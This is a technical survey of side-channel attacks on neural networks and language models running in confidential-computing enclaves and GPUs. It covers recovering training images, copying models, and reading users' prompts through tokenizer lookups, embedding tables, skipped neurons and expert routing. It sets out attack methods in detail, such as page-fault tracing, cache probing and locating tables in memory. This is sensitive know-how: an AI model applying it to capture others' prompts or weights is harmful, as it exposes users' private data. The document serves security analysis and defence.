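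The attack uses three neural networks. The first turns traces into rough pictures, and the second turns real images into equally rough pictures so that the two can be compared. The third generates new faces or X-rays from lists of numbers. The attack repeatedly adjusts the list until the generated image, once roughened, resembles the rough picture made from the traces. Recovering about 100 images takes less than a second.

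Unlike HyperTheft, this attack requires the attacker to query the victim with images. The attacker records the trace that each image causes but doesn't need the victim's answers. The attacker must train the first two networks again for every victim, which took between 15 minutes and five hours. These networks still worked after the owner slightly retrained the victim, changing about 80% of its weights, but not after the owner replaced it with a different network.

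The attacker does not need to know the weights or the architecture, but must have images in the same format as the customer's. For example, an attacker with only face photographs cannot recover X-rays. Yuan and colleagues tested attackers whose images were in the right format and covered all, some or none of the victim's classes.

### How closely the images matched

They scored the recovered images in several ways. Prediction consistency is the share of recovered images that the victim model assigns to the same class as the originals. For tasks without classes, such as comparing faces, it is the share whose output is closer to the original's than a random image's is. In the similarity test, a program compares each recovered image with 100 candidates from the same class, including the original, and the score is how often the original is the closest match. Guessing would succeed 1% of the time,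 and recovering only the class is not enough to identify the original.

The following table gives the results for customers' inputs, with Glow first and PyTorch second in each pair.

| Victim's inputs | Attacker's images | Prediction consistency | Level expected from guessing | Similarity test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0–9 | Digits 0–9 | 98% / 67% | 10% | 98% / 69% |
| Digits 0–4 | Digits 5–9 | 98% / 63% | 20% | 98% / 65% |
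| Faces | Other people's faces | 98% / 82% | 50% | 87% / 70% |
| X-rays, 14 diseases | 7 of the diseases | 90% / 77% | 7% | 85% / 64% |
| X-rays, 14 diseases | Healthy patients only | 78% / 69% | 7% | 67% / 55% |
| Photographs, 100 classes | The same classes | 95% / 87% | 50% | 93% / 82% |
| Videos of 6 actions | Same actions, other people | 43% / 34% | 17% | 52% / 37% |

Compiled programs leaked more than PyTorch. The researchers attribute this partly to the compiled programs' compact use of memory, which makes repeats more common, and partly to PyTorch's multithreading, which adds random repeats to the trace.

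These traces were also simulated with Pin. When ViT was the victim and the traces came from the coarser CIPHERLEAKS tool, the similarity scores were about 50% for faces, 36–38% for digits and 26% for X-rays. These scores are well above 1% but much lower than those in the table, and they are the only ones based on traces from an existing attack tool.

Classes missing from the attacker's data made little difference for digits but more for X-rays. An attacker who had only the digits 5 to 9 could recover 0 to 4 almost perfectly from a Glow program. For X-rays, the similarity score was 18 points lower with Glow and 9 points lower with PyTorch when the attacker had only images of healthy patients than when the attacker had images of seven diseases. The researchers also recovered recognisable pictures of raccoons with a generator trained without any raccoon images. They suggest that training on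 dogs and other furry animals was enough, but show only a few examples.

If the owner trains the network inside the enclave, the host can recover training images in the same way. Yuan and colleagues trained new networks on such images, which they labelled by querying the victim network. The new networks agreed with the victim on 82–90% of digits when the host had observed the forward computation in TensorFlow, and on 97% or more with the other three systems. For X-rays, agreement was 82–90% when the attacker had started with images of healthy patients only.

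The attacker also used these networks to design adversarial images, which made the victim misclassify 22–38% of digits. A standard method limited to 20 queries to the victim never succeeded. On X-rays, the success rate was 97.5%, compared with 19% for the standard method. Attempts to make the victim classify a diseased lung as healthy succeeded only 12% of the time.

### How much comes from the trace

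A generator trained on faces will produce a convincing face even if the trace contains nothing useful, so a realistic result is not evidence that the attack worked. The tests have to show that the image or the weights depend on the particular victim.

In CipherSteal's similarity test, a generator that ignored the trace would pick out the right image 1% of the time, so scores of 26% to 98% must reflect information from the trace. The X-ray results support this. Without the trace, a generator trained only on X-rays of healthy patients could not have determined which of 14 diseases a new patient had, yet the victim model gave the recovered image the same diagnosis as the original in 69–78% of cases.

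The same tests provide less evidence about the details. Singling out one image among 100 takes fewer than seven bits of information, and a face with the right pose, skin colour and hair could pass even if the rest came only from the generator. The first stage alone produced accurate images of digits, but its images of faces, X-rays and photographs were usually unrecognisable, so much of the visible detail in the final versions must come from the generator's training.

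Its mistakes fit this explanation. The researchers inspected 500 recovered faces and found four that differed greatly from the originals, two missing a cap and two missing lettering. Yuan and colleagues point out that a face-recognition network may ignore such details and that they are rarely private. In an X-ray, however, the unusual feature may be what the patient wants to keep secret. When the attacker had only healthy images, between 22% and 31% of the recovered X-rays led to a different diagnosis, and the attacker would have no obvious way to tell which ones.

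The networks trained on recovered images are much weaker evidence. In one test with Glow programs, the researchers recorded only one in every 64 memory writes. For traces from deep layers, the share of recovered digits that the victim classified like the originals fell from 98% to 60%, but networks trained on recovered digits still agreed with the victim 98% of the time. Any realistic digits would probably have worked almost as well, since the victim supplied the labels. The paper doesn't report training a network on digits generated without a trace, which would have shown whether this is true.

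#### The victim's weights or its input?

HyperTheft's two-class tests include a partial control, because the hypernetwork was not trained on the victim's classes. Without information from the trace, there would have been no basis for choosing which pictures to label "yes", and accuracy would have been about 50%. Accuracy of 77% or more therefore means that the trace contributed some information.

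The one test without classes, in which the victim predicted share prices, provides no such assurance. The hypernetwork had trained on other companies' shares, and the copy's average squared error was 1.49–1.97, almost the same as the victim's 1.46–1.95. But predicting that the next price will be close to the last one works fairly well for any company, so a hypernetwork that always produced the same sensible forecaster might have scored just as well without a trace.

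Even in the two-class tests, it is unclear what information the trace contributed. A trace depends on both the weights and the input, and CipherSteal shows that it can reveal the input. If the victim is processing a picture of a cat, the hypernetwork might extract rough features of the cat and produce a network that puts similar pictures in the same class. That network would perform the task reasonably well, but it would be based on the customer's picture and contain nothing from the owner's training.

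There is some evidence against this explanation. CipherSteal's link between traces and images did not work for a different network, and HyperTheft has to work on networks it has never seen. But working out an unfamiliar network's function from its trace should be no easier than working out its input. Yuan and colleagues attribute HyperTheft's success across architectures to basic operations they all share, and these operations would also help it extract the input.

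The fidelity figures suggest that something of the victim itself does get through. Take the midpoints of the ranges for LeNet on X-rays, where the victim was right 92.5% of the time and the copy 85.5%. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on

0.925 × 0.855 + 0.075 × 0.145 ≈ 0.80

or about 80% of images. They actually agreed on 87–91%. However, separately trained networks also tend to make mistakes on the same difficult images, so part of this agreement would occur anyway. The membership-inference result points the same way, since a customer's picture contains no record of what was in the training data. But its 50% baseline is what guessing would achieve, not a measurement with an unrelated network.

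Yuan's doctoral thesis, *Side Channel Analysis for AI Infrastructures* (2024), tests how HyperTheft performs with incomplete traces. With one in every 32 writes recorded, the standard copies were still 84–88% accurate, and with one in 64 they were 72–83% accurate. The attack evidently needs only a small part of the trace, but it gets worse when too much is missing. Neither the thesis nor the published paper shows what happens with a blank or scrambled trace.

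Two further experiments would separate the effect of the victim's weights from that of its input. One would run the same picture through a network trained for a different task and check whether the resulting copy is worse. The other would give the hypernetwork the picture instead of the trace. Yuan and colleagues have published their code and data, so other researchers could try both.

### Whether a copy with 77% accuracy is theft

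Judged by its performance, the copy is at most a partial theft of the victim model. Its 77% accuracy on a two-class task is a little under two-thirds of the way from guessing to the victim's accuracy. It makes 23 mistakes per 100 images, while the victim makes 5 to 10. A hospital that would pay for the original would have no use for the copy, and a competitor could not sell it as equivalent.

Voting, however, brought the ten-class copies up to the victim's level at no extra risk to the attacker, because it uses traces already recorded. The X-ray copies, at 83–89%, were also closer to their originals than the lowest-scoring copies were, and they could recognise diseases for which the attacker had no images. If those results really come from the victim's weights, the attacker has gained an ability that would otherwise require hard-to-obtain patient data.

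An attacker can also improve a weak copy by training it further. Yuan and colleagues considered an attacker who does have images of the victim's classes and can send queries. To reach 90–95% accuracy, training a network from scratch on the victim's answers took at least 80% as many queries as there were images in the victim's training set. Starting from the generated weights took about 15%. For a victim trained on 10,000 images, that is about 1,500 queries instead of at least 8,000.

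Some of this saving probably doesn't come from the trace. Engineers routinely need less data when they start from a network trained on similar images, and the hypernetwork had learned from 28 such tasks. The paper compares only with training from scratch. The fair comparison would be with a network that the attacker had first trained on the other eight classes, which requires no queries.

The tests also don't cover the models that would be most expensive to replace. The largest classification task had ten classes, while publicly available networks can distinguish the 1,000 classes normally used with ImageNet. Copying a private model with 1,000 classes would take at least 1,000 recorded runs, or around 7,500 if the classes arrived at random, and a separate yes-or-no network for each class. With 1,000 networks run on each picture, even a low rate of false "yes" answers would cause frequent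 mistakes.

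## Recovering prompts and answers from language models

To reconstruct images in *CipherSteal*, Yuan and colleagues needed the ciphertext of the values that a network wrote. A host can recover a language model's prompts and answers without seeing any ciphertext, because the text also determines which memory addresses the program reads.

A language model's tokenizer first splits a prompt into tokens (words or parts of words) and looks up each token's number in a table. The model uses this number to look up a row of a second table, the embedding table. The row is a long list of numbers that represents the token. The model passes these lists through a series of layers and calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. It chooses one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

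Unlike matrix multiplication, a table lookup reads only the entries it needs, so the memory addresses it accesses depend on the text. Some systems also save time by skipping the weights of neurons that are inactive for the current token, which makes the addresses accessed within the layers depend on the text too. Researchers have used both effects to recover text from virtual machines protected by TDX.

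### Watching a TDX machine

Hornetz and colleagues found four ways for the host to observe a TDX virtual machine's memory accesses:

- SEPTrace is the page-fault channel, which the host operates by asking the TDX module to block pages.
- Load+Probe times an attempt to read the virtual machine's memory, which returns only a fixed pattern but takes longer if the virtual machine has recently used that cache line.
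- TSX-Probe makes the same attempt inside a hardware transaction, a group of memory operations that the processor either completes or cancels as a whole, and the processor cancels it if the line is in that core's cache.
- MWAIT-Probe puts a processor core to sleep until something accesses a chosen line, so the core wakes when the virtual machine uses it.

SEPTrace locates memory accesses to within a page, while the other three methods locate them to within a 64-byte line. The methods worked on all three generations of Xeon server processors that Hornetz and colleagues tested. On the old AES cipher used as a benchmark, TSX-Probe succeeded every time with 100 encryptions for each value of the chosen byte. Load+Probe with timing needed 2,000 encryptions per value and succeeded 99.4% of the time.

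The researchers' tool, TDXRay, combines page blocking with cache measurements. The host blocks the pages of interest. When the virtual machine needs one of them, the host unblocks it and lets the program continue until it needs another blocked page. The host then checks which of the earlier page's 64 lines are in the cache and blocks it again. If the program might take too long to reach another page of interest, the host also blocks a page that the program always uses soon afterwards. This produces an ordered trace of individual cache lines without single-stepping, which TDX makes difficult.

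### How a tokenizer reveals words

The tokenizer in llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models on ordinary computers, stores its vocabulary in a hash map. A hash function turns each piece of text into a bucket number, and each bucket has a list of entries, each containing a token's text and number. The tokenizer goes through the list until it finds the entry with the matching text.

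Hornetz and colleagues give the example "Hello World", which consists of the tokens "Hello" and " World", the second including the space. The hash function assigns "Hello" to bucket 2,813, where the tokenizer checks "PAINT" before it finds "Hello". For " World" it goes to bucket 3,642 and checks " Gener" and "thereum" before it finds " World". All five entries are on different pages, so the host sees two page accesses for the first token and three for the second. The program uses the same page after every search, so the host can tell where each search ended.

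The last entry accessed in a search is normally the token. However, entries do not line up with cache lines, so the lines that the host sees for "Hello" could also belong to "fection", which is stored beside it. The host can tell them apart because the hash function is public and a search never leaves its bucket. "PAINT" and "Hello" are both in bucket 2,813, but "fection" is in bucket 1,712, so an earlier access to "PAINT" rules out "fection". If the search ends at the first entry, there is no earlier access to compare, and the attack picks the candidate that comes first on the page, which is usually right.

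When the tokenizer searches for text that is not in the vocabulary, it reaches the end of a list without a match, and the attack wrongly records the last entry as a token. This happens often because llama.cpp tries many overlapping fragments, such as "Pl", "le" and "ea" for "Please", to find where to split the text. After splitting the text, it looks up the final tokens in order, so the trace for a one-line prompt contains a stretch that spells out the whole prompt.

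### Finding the table in memory

To interpret the trace, the host must know where each table entry is in memory. The vocabulary is usually public, even when a company has adapted the weights, and llama.cpp always arranges the table the same way within its address space. The operating system scatters the table's pages across the machine's memory but leaves the contents of each page in place, so once the host locates one token, it knows where every other token on that page is. For Llama 3.2, the host therefore needs to locate only 2,175 pages instead of 128,256 tokens.

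The attacker finds each page by sending three prompts to the model. The first repeats a token about ten times, the second repeats it about twenty times, and the third repeats a different token. If the program uses a page twice as often for the second prompt as for the first, and never for the third, the page probably holds the entry. About three pages usually pass this test, and the attacker identifies the right one from the order in which the program uses them.

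Hornetz and colleagues needed about 10 seconds per page, or roughly six hours in total, and located nearly every page correctly. An attacker has to do this only once per run of the program, because the table doesn't move until the program restarts. The researchers also describe how to test many tokens together, which would reduce the prompts needed from about 4,000 to about 120, but they report no results for this version.

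The search works only if the attacker can use the service. Anyone can send prompts to a public chatbot, but a virtual machine that serves a single company may accept prompts only from that company's staff.

### How much of the prompts the attack recovered

The researchers ran llama.cpp in a TDX virtual machine with a single processor core. They attacked versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 and Google's Gemma 3 with about a billion parameters each, which is small for a language model. They gave each model 500 one-sentence questions from a public dataset, and the host observed each question once. For this test, they assumed that the attacker had already located the table.

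They scored each recovered question with the formula

similarity = 1 − edits ÷ length of the longer text

where "edits" is the smallest number of characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. For example, "What is the capital of France?" has 30 characters, so a version with "capitol" would score 1 − 1/30, or about 97%.

In a separate test, the prompts were 500 invented customer profiles with names, addresses, Social Security numbers and credit card details. The following table gives the results of both tests.

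| | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions: average similarity | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Questions: recovered perfectly | 287 of 500 | 316 of 500 |
| Questions: similarity below 50% | 26 of 500 | 14 of 500 |
| Profiles: Social Security number recovered | 90.8% | 99.8% |
| Profiles: all card details recovered | 79.2% | 93.6% |

The attack recovered more than half of the questions perfectly, and the others were on average about 80% similar to the originals for Llama and 84% for Gemma. Tokenizing a question under observation took an average of 62 milliseconds with Llama and 346 with Gemma, so a user would hardly notice the delay.

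The scores for the questions depend partly on another language model. The raw output mixes the prompt with stray fragments, so the researchers used GPT5-nano, a small OpenAI model, to extract the prompt. GPT5-nano may have corrected some errors by guessing, particularly since the questions come from a widely used dataset that it could have seen in training.

The test with customer profiles avoids this problem because the researchers used no language model to clean the output and counted an item only if it appeared there exactly. Nobody could guess a random card number from context, so these results show that the trace itself contained the details. Longer items, such as home addresses, were harder to recover without an error, but many errors were trivial. With Llama, for instance, the attack often turned "Ave." into "Ave/".

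#### Answers

A program also needs a table to turn the model's answer back into text. In llama.cpp, this table is a plain array with 40 bytes per token. Eight entries fit into five 64-byte cache lines, and each entry occupies a different line or pair of lines, so a host that sees exactly which lines the program uses could identify the token. Hornetz and colleagues expect such an attack to work but did not try it.

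### The embedding table

Lookups in the embedding table reveal answers as well as prompts, because the model looks up each token it generates before producing the next. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025) exploited this in *I Know What You Said*, using an ordinary program without special privileges on the same personal computer as the language model. The model was not running in an enclave.

Most software for running models locally maps the model file directly into memory, and the operating system shares one copy among all programs that open the file. The spying program opens it too and applies Flush+Reload to one address in each row of the embedding table. If an address loads quickly, the model has probably just used that row's token.

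The tokens of an answer appear one at a time and at regular intervals, so a missed token leaves a gap and a false reading usually falls between the expected times. Gao and colleagues trained a language model on artificial examples to correct such errors using the timing. The tokens of a prompt are harder to reconstruct, because the model under attack looks them up almost simultaneously and the attacker sees them in a scrambled order. A second trained language model reorders them, using the recovered answer as a guide.

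Across five models running in llama.cpp, the recovered answers were on average 94.8% similar to the originals, and the recovered prompts 82.7%. For prompts of around 200 tokens, similarity was only 32–34%, because the number of possible token orders grows extremely fast with length.

The researchers also report that 99.9% of the recovered prompts conveyed the private content of the originals, according to a measure of similarity in meaning that they calibrated with a survey. But this test is lenient, since in one experiment 95.8% of the prompts guessed from the answer alone passed, compared with 99.7% when the researchers also used the prompt's cache readings. The readings improved the wording more, raising its similarity to the original from 55% to 76%.

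Flush+Reload does not work against an enclave, but a malicious host might be able to use page faults instead. If a model represents each token by 4,096 two-byte numbers, each row of its embedding table fills two whole memory pages, so page faults could reveal which tokens the model looks up. Gao and colleagues did not test this.

### What skipping neurons reveals

Most of a language model's layers contain a feed-forward network with thousands of neurons. For every token, each neuron computes a single number, its activation, and multiplies its own list of outgoing weights by that number. The network adds up the results:

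output = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

Here a₁ is the activation of the first neuron and w₁ is its list of outgoing weights. If ReLU has set a₂ to zero, a₂w₂ is a list of zeros, and the program can skip w₂ without changing the output. This saves a lot of work, because in many models most neurons are inactive for any given token. *SparSEEty* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2026) examined three models with ReLU or a variant of it and found that the average neuron was active for 1.5% to 26% of tokens, depending on the model.

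Skipping inactive neurons makes memory accesses depend on the text. The program reads w₂ only for tokens that activate the second neuron, so a host that sees whether it reads w₂ learns something about the token. Relocate-Vote needs readable ciphertext to find zero activations, but skipping also reveals them through memory addresses, which the host can observe on TDX.

#### One neuron, one page

Page faults are usually too coarse to distinguish small pieces of data, but they can identify individual neurons in a large model. In four of the five models that Jo and colleagues attacked, each neuron has 4,096 outgoing weights of two bytes each, which take up 8,192 bytes, or two pages. Wherever this list of weights starts in memory, it fills at least one whole page, so a fault on that page shows that the neuron was active.

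The host finds these pages while the model is loading. The virtual machine reads the model file from a disk that the host provides, so the host sees which parts of the file the machine requests. The data arrive in shared memory, and the program then copies them to a private page. Just before the copy, the host blocks the 16,000 most recently allocated pages, and the resulting fault shows which page receives the weights. Unlike the search for the tokenizer's table, this method needs no prompts.

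The host must also detect where one token ends and the next begins. It blocks access to two pages of code that every thread of the program runs for each token, and uses the faults on those pages as markers. This keeps the prompt's tokens in order, even though the model processes them as a batch.

#### Choosing the neurons

Watching every neuron would slow the model down so much that the owner might notice. Jo and colleagues watched only 100 neurons in the first layer, where activations depend mostly on the current token rather than on the text before it.

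Fifteen neurons could in theory be enough for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, because 15 on-or-off readings have 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible patterns. In practice it takes more, since some neurons respond to the same tokens and many are nearly always off. The information from a single neuron, in bits, is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

where p is the share of tokens that activate it. A neuron that is active half the time provides one bit per token, while one that is active 1.5% of the time provides only about 0.11 bits. The attacker runs a copy of the model on public text, picks the neuron with the most information, and then repeatedly adds the one that contributes most to those already chosen.

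#### From patterns to words

The attacker recovers the text one token at a time. Given the tokens recovered so far, the copy of the model predicts how likely each token is to come next. The attacker tries the tokens from most to least likely, works out which of the 100 neurons each would activate, and accepts the first token whose activations match the observed pattern. If the text so far is "Answer: The date of the first ever", the copy might rank "Test" and "match" near the top, and the attacker would check whether either fits the pattern.

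When the attack observes too few neurons, several tokens match and it picks the most likely one, so its mistakes look plausible to a reader. With 40 neurons observed in OPT-6.7b, "19 April 1984" became "19 April 2001", and with 30 neurons in another model, "November" became "September". The rest of the text was correct in both examples, so the mistake did not lead to errors in later tokens.

The accuracy comes mainly from the trace rather than the model's ability to guess text. When the researchers used the same guessing procedure but watched 100 randomly chosen neurons in OPT-6.7b instead of the most informative ones, the recovered text scored below 0.1 on BLEU. BLEU is a standard measure of how many short sequences of words or tokens two texts share, and identical texts score 1.

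### How well SparSEEty worked

Jo and colleagues ran five models with around seven billion parameters in a TDX virtual machine with 16 virtual processor cores. They used PowerInfer, a serving system that skips inactive neurons. Two of the models, Llama-2-7b and Gemma-7b, have activation functions that rarely produce exact zeros, so the researchers modified PowerInfer to treat the smallest half of the activations as zero. Without such a change, these two models would not have this leak.

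With 100 neurons, the recovered prompts and answers had BLEU scores above 0.95 for every model and all five sets of prompts, which included medical and legal texts. Four models needed about 30 neurons to come close to a perfect score. OPT-6.7b needed at least 80 because it has the least active neurons.

The attack slowed the models by 3.7–7.2%, which an owner could easily mistake for normal variation. Watching all the neurons in the first layer slowed them by 33–114%.

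#### Private adapters

Companies often take a public model and train a small set of additional weights, known as an adapter. An attacker can download the public model but not the adapter, so the attacker's copy will activate slightly different neurons than the company's model. Jo and colleagues tested this with adapters trained to write personalised news headlines. Four of the models still scored at least 0.98 when the researchers watched 200 neurons, and OPT-6.7b scored 0.91 with 400.

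This is good evidence only for light adaptation. The adapters were small and changed only the attention layers, not the feed-forward networks. Retraining all of a model's weights could change its first-layer patterns much more.

The attack also depends on which neurons run on the main processor. When a graphics processor handled the more active half of each layer, three of the models still leaked their text completely, but the score for OPT-6.7b fell to 0.03.

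### What each attack needs

The two attacks on TDX have different requirements, so a service that is safe from one may be vulnerable to the other. The table also includes the attack on embedding tables.

| | Tokenizer table | Embedding table | Skipped neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Hornetz and colleagues | Gao and colleagues | Jo and colleagues |
| Attacker | Host | Ordinary program on the same computer | Host |
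| Enclave | Intel TDX | None | Intel TDX |
| What the attacker must know | Vocabulary | Layout of the model file and vocabulary | Weights of the base model |
| Must the attacker send prompts? | Yes, to find the table | No | No |
| What the victim's software must do | Look up tokens in an ordinary hash map | Share the model file in memory | Skip inactive neurons |
| Text recovered in tests | Prompts | Prompts and answers | Prompts and answers |

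A public chatbot with secret weights and a standard vocabulary meets the conditions for the tokenizer attack. A company that runs a model with public weights for its own staff is better protected from that attack because the host cannot send prompts. However, it is exposed to SparSEEty if its software skips neurons. Jo and colleagues note that an attacker who can send prompts might not need the weights for SparSEEty either, since they could record which neurons each token activates and compare the victim's patterns with those.

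The tokenizer attack probably applies more widely, because every language model needs a tokenizer, whereas skipping neurons is an optional way to speed up inference that an operator can turn off. Developers can also write data-oblivious tokenizers, but each lookup then takes much longer.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Many recent language models are mixtures of experts, in which a small router selects the subnetworks, or experts, that process each token, and the model skips the rest. The selection depends on the text, so it can leak information in the same way as skipped neurons. Most research on this leak does not involve enclaves.

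Ding, Xu and colleagues (*MoEcho*, 2025) attacked DeepSeek-V2 Lite, which uses six of the 64 experts in a layer for each token. The attacker is a program or virtual machine that shares hardware with the victim. On a CPU, it watches the cache and memory pages, and on a GPU, it uses performance counters or the cache that stores page locations.

The attacker learns less about prompts than about answers. DeepSeek's software groups the prompt's tokens by expert before processing them, which reveals how many tokens each expert received but not which ones. These counts may still reveal the prompt's subject. In a test on invented medical prompts, the counts for 353 of the model's 1,664 experts differed significantly between prompts about the common cold and prompts about haemophilia, and the counts for 85 experts differed significantly between prompts about liver cancer and prompts about colon cancer.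 The model processes its answer one token at a time, so the attacker can see which experts each token used. Ding and colleagues report inferring private details from health records with 99.8% success and reconstructing answers with 92.8% success.

*Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Nuriyev and Kulp, 2026) examines how much an attacker could learn from a complete record of the router's choices. The researchers used gpt-oss-20b, which chooses four of 32 experts in each of its 24 layers. There are 35,960 ways to choose four experts from 32, so the choices reveal at most about 15 bits of information per layer, or 363 bits per token. Choices in different layers carry overlapping information, and the researchers estimate that the total is at most 206 bits. An attacker needs fewer than 18 bits to identify one token in the model's vocabulary of 201,088.

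Nuriyev and Kulp trained a network to translate these records back into text, and it recovered 91.2% of the tokens in 32-token passages. A simpler network that processed each token separately recovered 63.1%. However, they took the records directly from the model instead of capturing them through a side channel, and they assumed that the attacker sees every layer. Their records also include the choices for each token of a prompt, which Ding and colleagues could not observe. The 91.2% is therefore an estimate of what a very good side channel might reveal.

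*Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) describes another attack, which does not require observing the hardware. It targets services that process several customers' prompts together and let each expert choose its tokens from the whole batch. One customer's text can then affect how the model handles another's, and an attacker in the same batch can use this to extract the other prompt. The researchers consider the attack infeasible against real systems at present.

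Kalyanapu and colleagues identified the chosen expert from AMX delays, which also occur inside SGX. A host might also be able to follow the routing through page faults, because an expert has so many neurons that its weights fill far more than one page. Neither Ding and colleagues nor Nuriyev and Kulp tried this.

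## Which deployments the demonstrated attacks cover

Researchers have attacked networks with between 2,221 and 13 billion parameters, and each attack depends on different conditions. The following table compares the main attacks, all of which require control of the host. Dizani and colleagues and Gao and colleagues needed only an ordinary account on the machine, but neither group attacked an enclave. The run counts exclude preparation, such as the about 4,000 prompts that locate a tokenizer's table.

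| Study | What it recovered | Enclave | What the attacker must know | Must the attacker send queries? | Runs observed | Largest network tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Architecture | Intel SGX | Library and its version | Yes | 50 | VGG-7, with seven layers of weights |
| Spielman and colleagues | First-layer weights | Intel SGX | Code and architecture | Yes, with chosen numbers | 24,000 or more | 2,221 parameters |
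| Zhang and colleagues | All weights, up to scaling | Intel SGX | Code that computes ReLU | Yes, and see numerical outputs | 11,000 or more | 44,426 parameters |
| Yuan and colleagues, *HyperTheft* | Functional copy | AMD SEV | Type of input and output | No | At least one per class | Image classifiers such as VGG and ResNet |
| Yuan and colleagues, *CipherSteal* | Images and videos | AMD SEV | Format of the inputs | Yes | One per input | Image classifiers, including ViT |
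| Yan, Huang and colleagues | Rough location of a place named in a prompt | AMD SEV-SNP | Weights and wording of the prompt | No | One per prompt | 13 billion parameters |
| Hornetz and colleagues | Prompts | Intel TDX | Program and vocabulary | Yes, to find the table | One per prompt | 1 billion parameters |
| Jo and colleagues | Prompts and answers | Intel TDX | Program and base weights | No | One per conversation | 8 billion parameters |

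Most of the traces in *HyperTheft* and *CipherSteal* came from a simulation, and Yan, Huang and colleagues imitated what an attacker would see of their language model. Of the studies in the table, only the last two extracted text from a language model inside a running enclave.

### The effect of model size

The largest network in the table from which an attack recovered exact weights had 44,426 parameters. The largest model from which Jo and colleagues recovered text had 8 billion, about 180,000 times as many. A prompt contains far less information than a set of weights. Identifying one of the 128,256 tokens in Llama 3.2's vocabulary takes 17 bits, so a prompt of 100 tokens contains at most 1,700 bits, while eight billion 16-bit weights contain up to 128 billion bits. Jo and colleagues observed one bit from each of 100 neurons per token. Even if every bit had revealed something new about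 the weights, they would have needed to observe more than a billion tokens to recover them all.

The methods for recovering exact weights are also poorly suited to language models. Spielman and colleagues adjusted an input in tiny steps until a neuron crossed a threshold. An attacker using a chatbot cannot make such fine adjustments, because they can choose only whole tokens, and the model turns each token into a fixed list of numbers.

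Larger models do not make attacks on prompts harder in the same way. The work needed to find a tokenizer's table depends on vocabulary size, not the number of weights. Page faults distinguish neurons more clearly in larger models, though compression can make them harder to distinguish again. At four bits per weight instead of 16, a neuron's 4,096 outgoing weights take up 2,048 bytes, so two neurons share a page and the host cannot tell which was active.

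A company that runs a published model on private data therefore has more reason to worry about these attacks than a developer whose main secret is a very large set of weights. The developer's customers may still be exposed to the tokenizer attack. Jo and colleagues compared their method with earlier ways of reconstructing a language model's text and found that the earlier methods all required either the model's weights or the ability to query it. An outsider would have neither if a company ran a secret model only for its own staff.

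All the experiments in the table ran the networks on the main processor, which is realistic for some services. Jo and colleagues cite research which found that this can cost less than using a confidential graphics processor (GPU) for moderate numbers of requests and prompt lengths. But the largest models depend on GPUs, and the host can observe much less of what happens there.

### What a confidential GPU hides

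Nvidia introduced a confidential mode with its Hopper generation of GPUs, which includes the H100, and extended it in the next generation, Blackwell. The host assigns the entire GPU to a confidential virtual machine on an AMD or Intel processor. The virtual machine can check a signed report of the GPU's identity and firmware before using the GPU.

Nvidia employees Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) explain in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* how data travel between the CPU and GPU. The virtual machine encrypts the data and places them in a bounce buffer, an area of shared memory that the host can read. The GPU then fetches and decrypts them. Each message uses a new initialisation vector, a number that changes the ciphertext, so identical data produce different ciphertexts. The repeated ciphertexts that Yuan and colleagues exploited therefore don't occur on this link.

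The GPU has to decrypt data to compute with them. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that the H100 encrypts neither its own memory nor NVLink, the direct connection between GPUs. Blackwell encrypts NVLink and, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), GPU memory too. The H100's memory would be difficult to tap because it is inside the same package as the processor. Nvidia does not claim to stop physical attacks that sophisticated.

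The GPU relies on a firewall for protection against software. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) tested the firewall on an H100 by reading the whole 16 MB range of addresses through which a host normally controls the card. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the four-byte fields returned a non-zero value. With it on, only 1,042 fields (0.02%) did, and nearly all the others returned zero. Nvidia does not publish what the 1,042 fields contain, and Gu and colleagues call on it to explain why they remain readable.

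Nvidia's confidential mode also closes some side channels. It turns off the GPU's performance counters, which Ding and colleagues had used to observe a mixture-of-experts model, and limits the server's remote-management controller to basic information about the card's health. Known cache attacks on GPUs typically require the attacker to run code on the same GPU, which other customers cannot do if one virtual machine has the whole card.

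When every layer runs on such a GPU, the host can no longer make the observations that the weight-recovery attacks in the table rely on. The GPU computes the activation functions, so the host can't study them by counting the main processor's instructions or comparing its energy readings, and the intermediate results are not in the main processor's memory. The weights do pass through the virtual machine's memory while the model loads, so the slow guessing method from *Heracles* might still work on AMD processors without ciphertext hiding.

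Two searches of the preprint server arXiv for work since 2025 and one general web search found no published attack that recovers weights from a confidential GPU through these channels, but three searches are too few to rule one out.

### What the host can still time or count

When a model runs on a GPU, the main processor still runs the tokenizer, chooses which requests to process next, sends work to the GPU and converts the answer back into text. Hornetz and colleagues argue that their attack would work just as well in this setup because it observes only the tokenizer, but they tested it only with the model on the main processor.

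The argument is convincing for the table lookups, since a tokenizer does the same work wherever the model runs. It is less certain for the server software. A large service may use a different tokenizer from the one in llama.cpp, and the attacker would have to analyse that tokenizer first. The service may also run several copies at once.

SparSEEty, the attack by Jo and colleagues, depends more on where the model runs. They acknowledge that running the whole model on a GPU might defeat it, but point out that many serving systems save GPU memory by running the less active neurons on the main processor. In that arrangement, four of their five models still leaked all or nearly all of their text.

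Data moving between the processors can reveal something too, even when the host cannot decrypt them. Gu and colleagues identified six paths between the virtual machine and an H100 and examined what the host could see on each:

- **Commands from the driver to the GPU's management processor.** The contents are encrypted, but most of the accompanying details are not. The host can follow the progress of the commands and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop them.
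- **Small memory transfers by the driver.** A transfer of 4,096 bytes takes noticeably longer than one of 8 to 256 bytes, so timing may reveal its size.
- **Memory faults on the GPU.** The fault reports are encrypted, but the host can see the position in the buffer where the next one will go.
- **Automatic movement of memory pages.** Parts of the command queue and the signals that mark a task as finished are unprotected.
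- **Erasing memory after use.** The completion signals are unprotected here as well.
- **Nvidia's CUDA software, which programs use to run work on the GPU.** Gu and colleagues could not assess this path because the code is closed.

These leaks reveal that something happened, and sometimes when or how much, but not the weights or the text. Gu and colleagues reported all of them to Nvidia. The gap in their analysis matters because AI programs send much of their work through CUDA.

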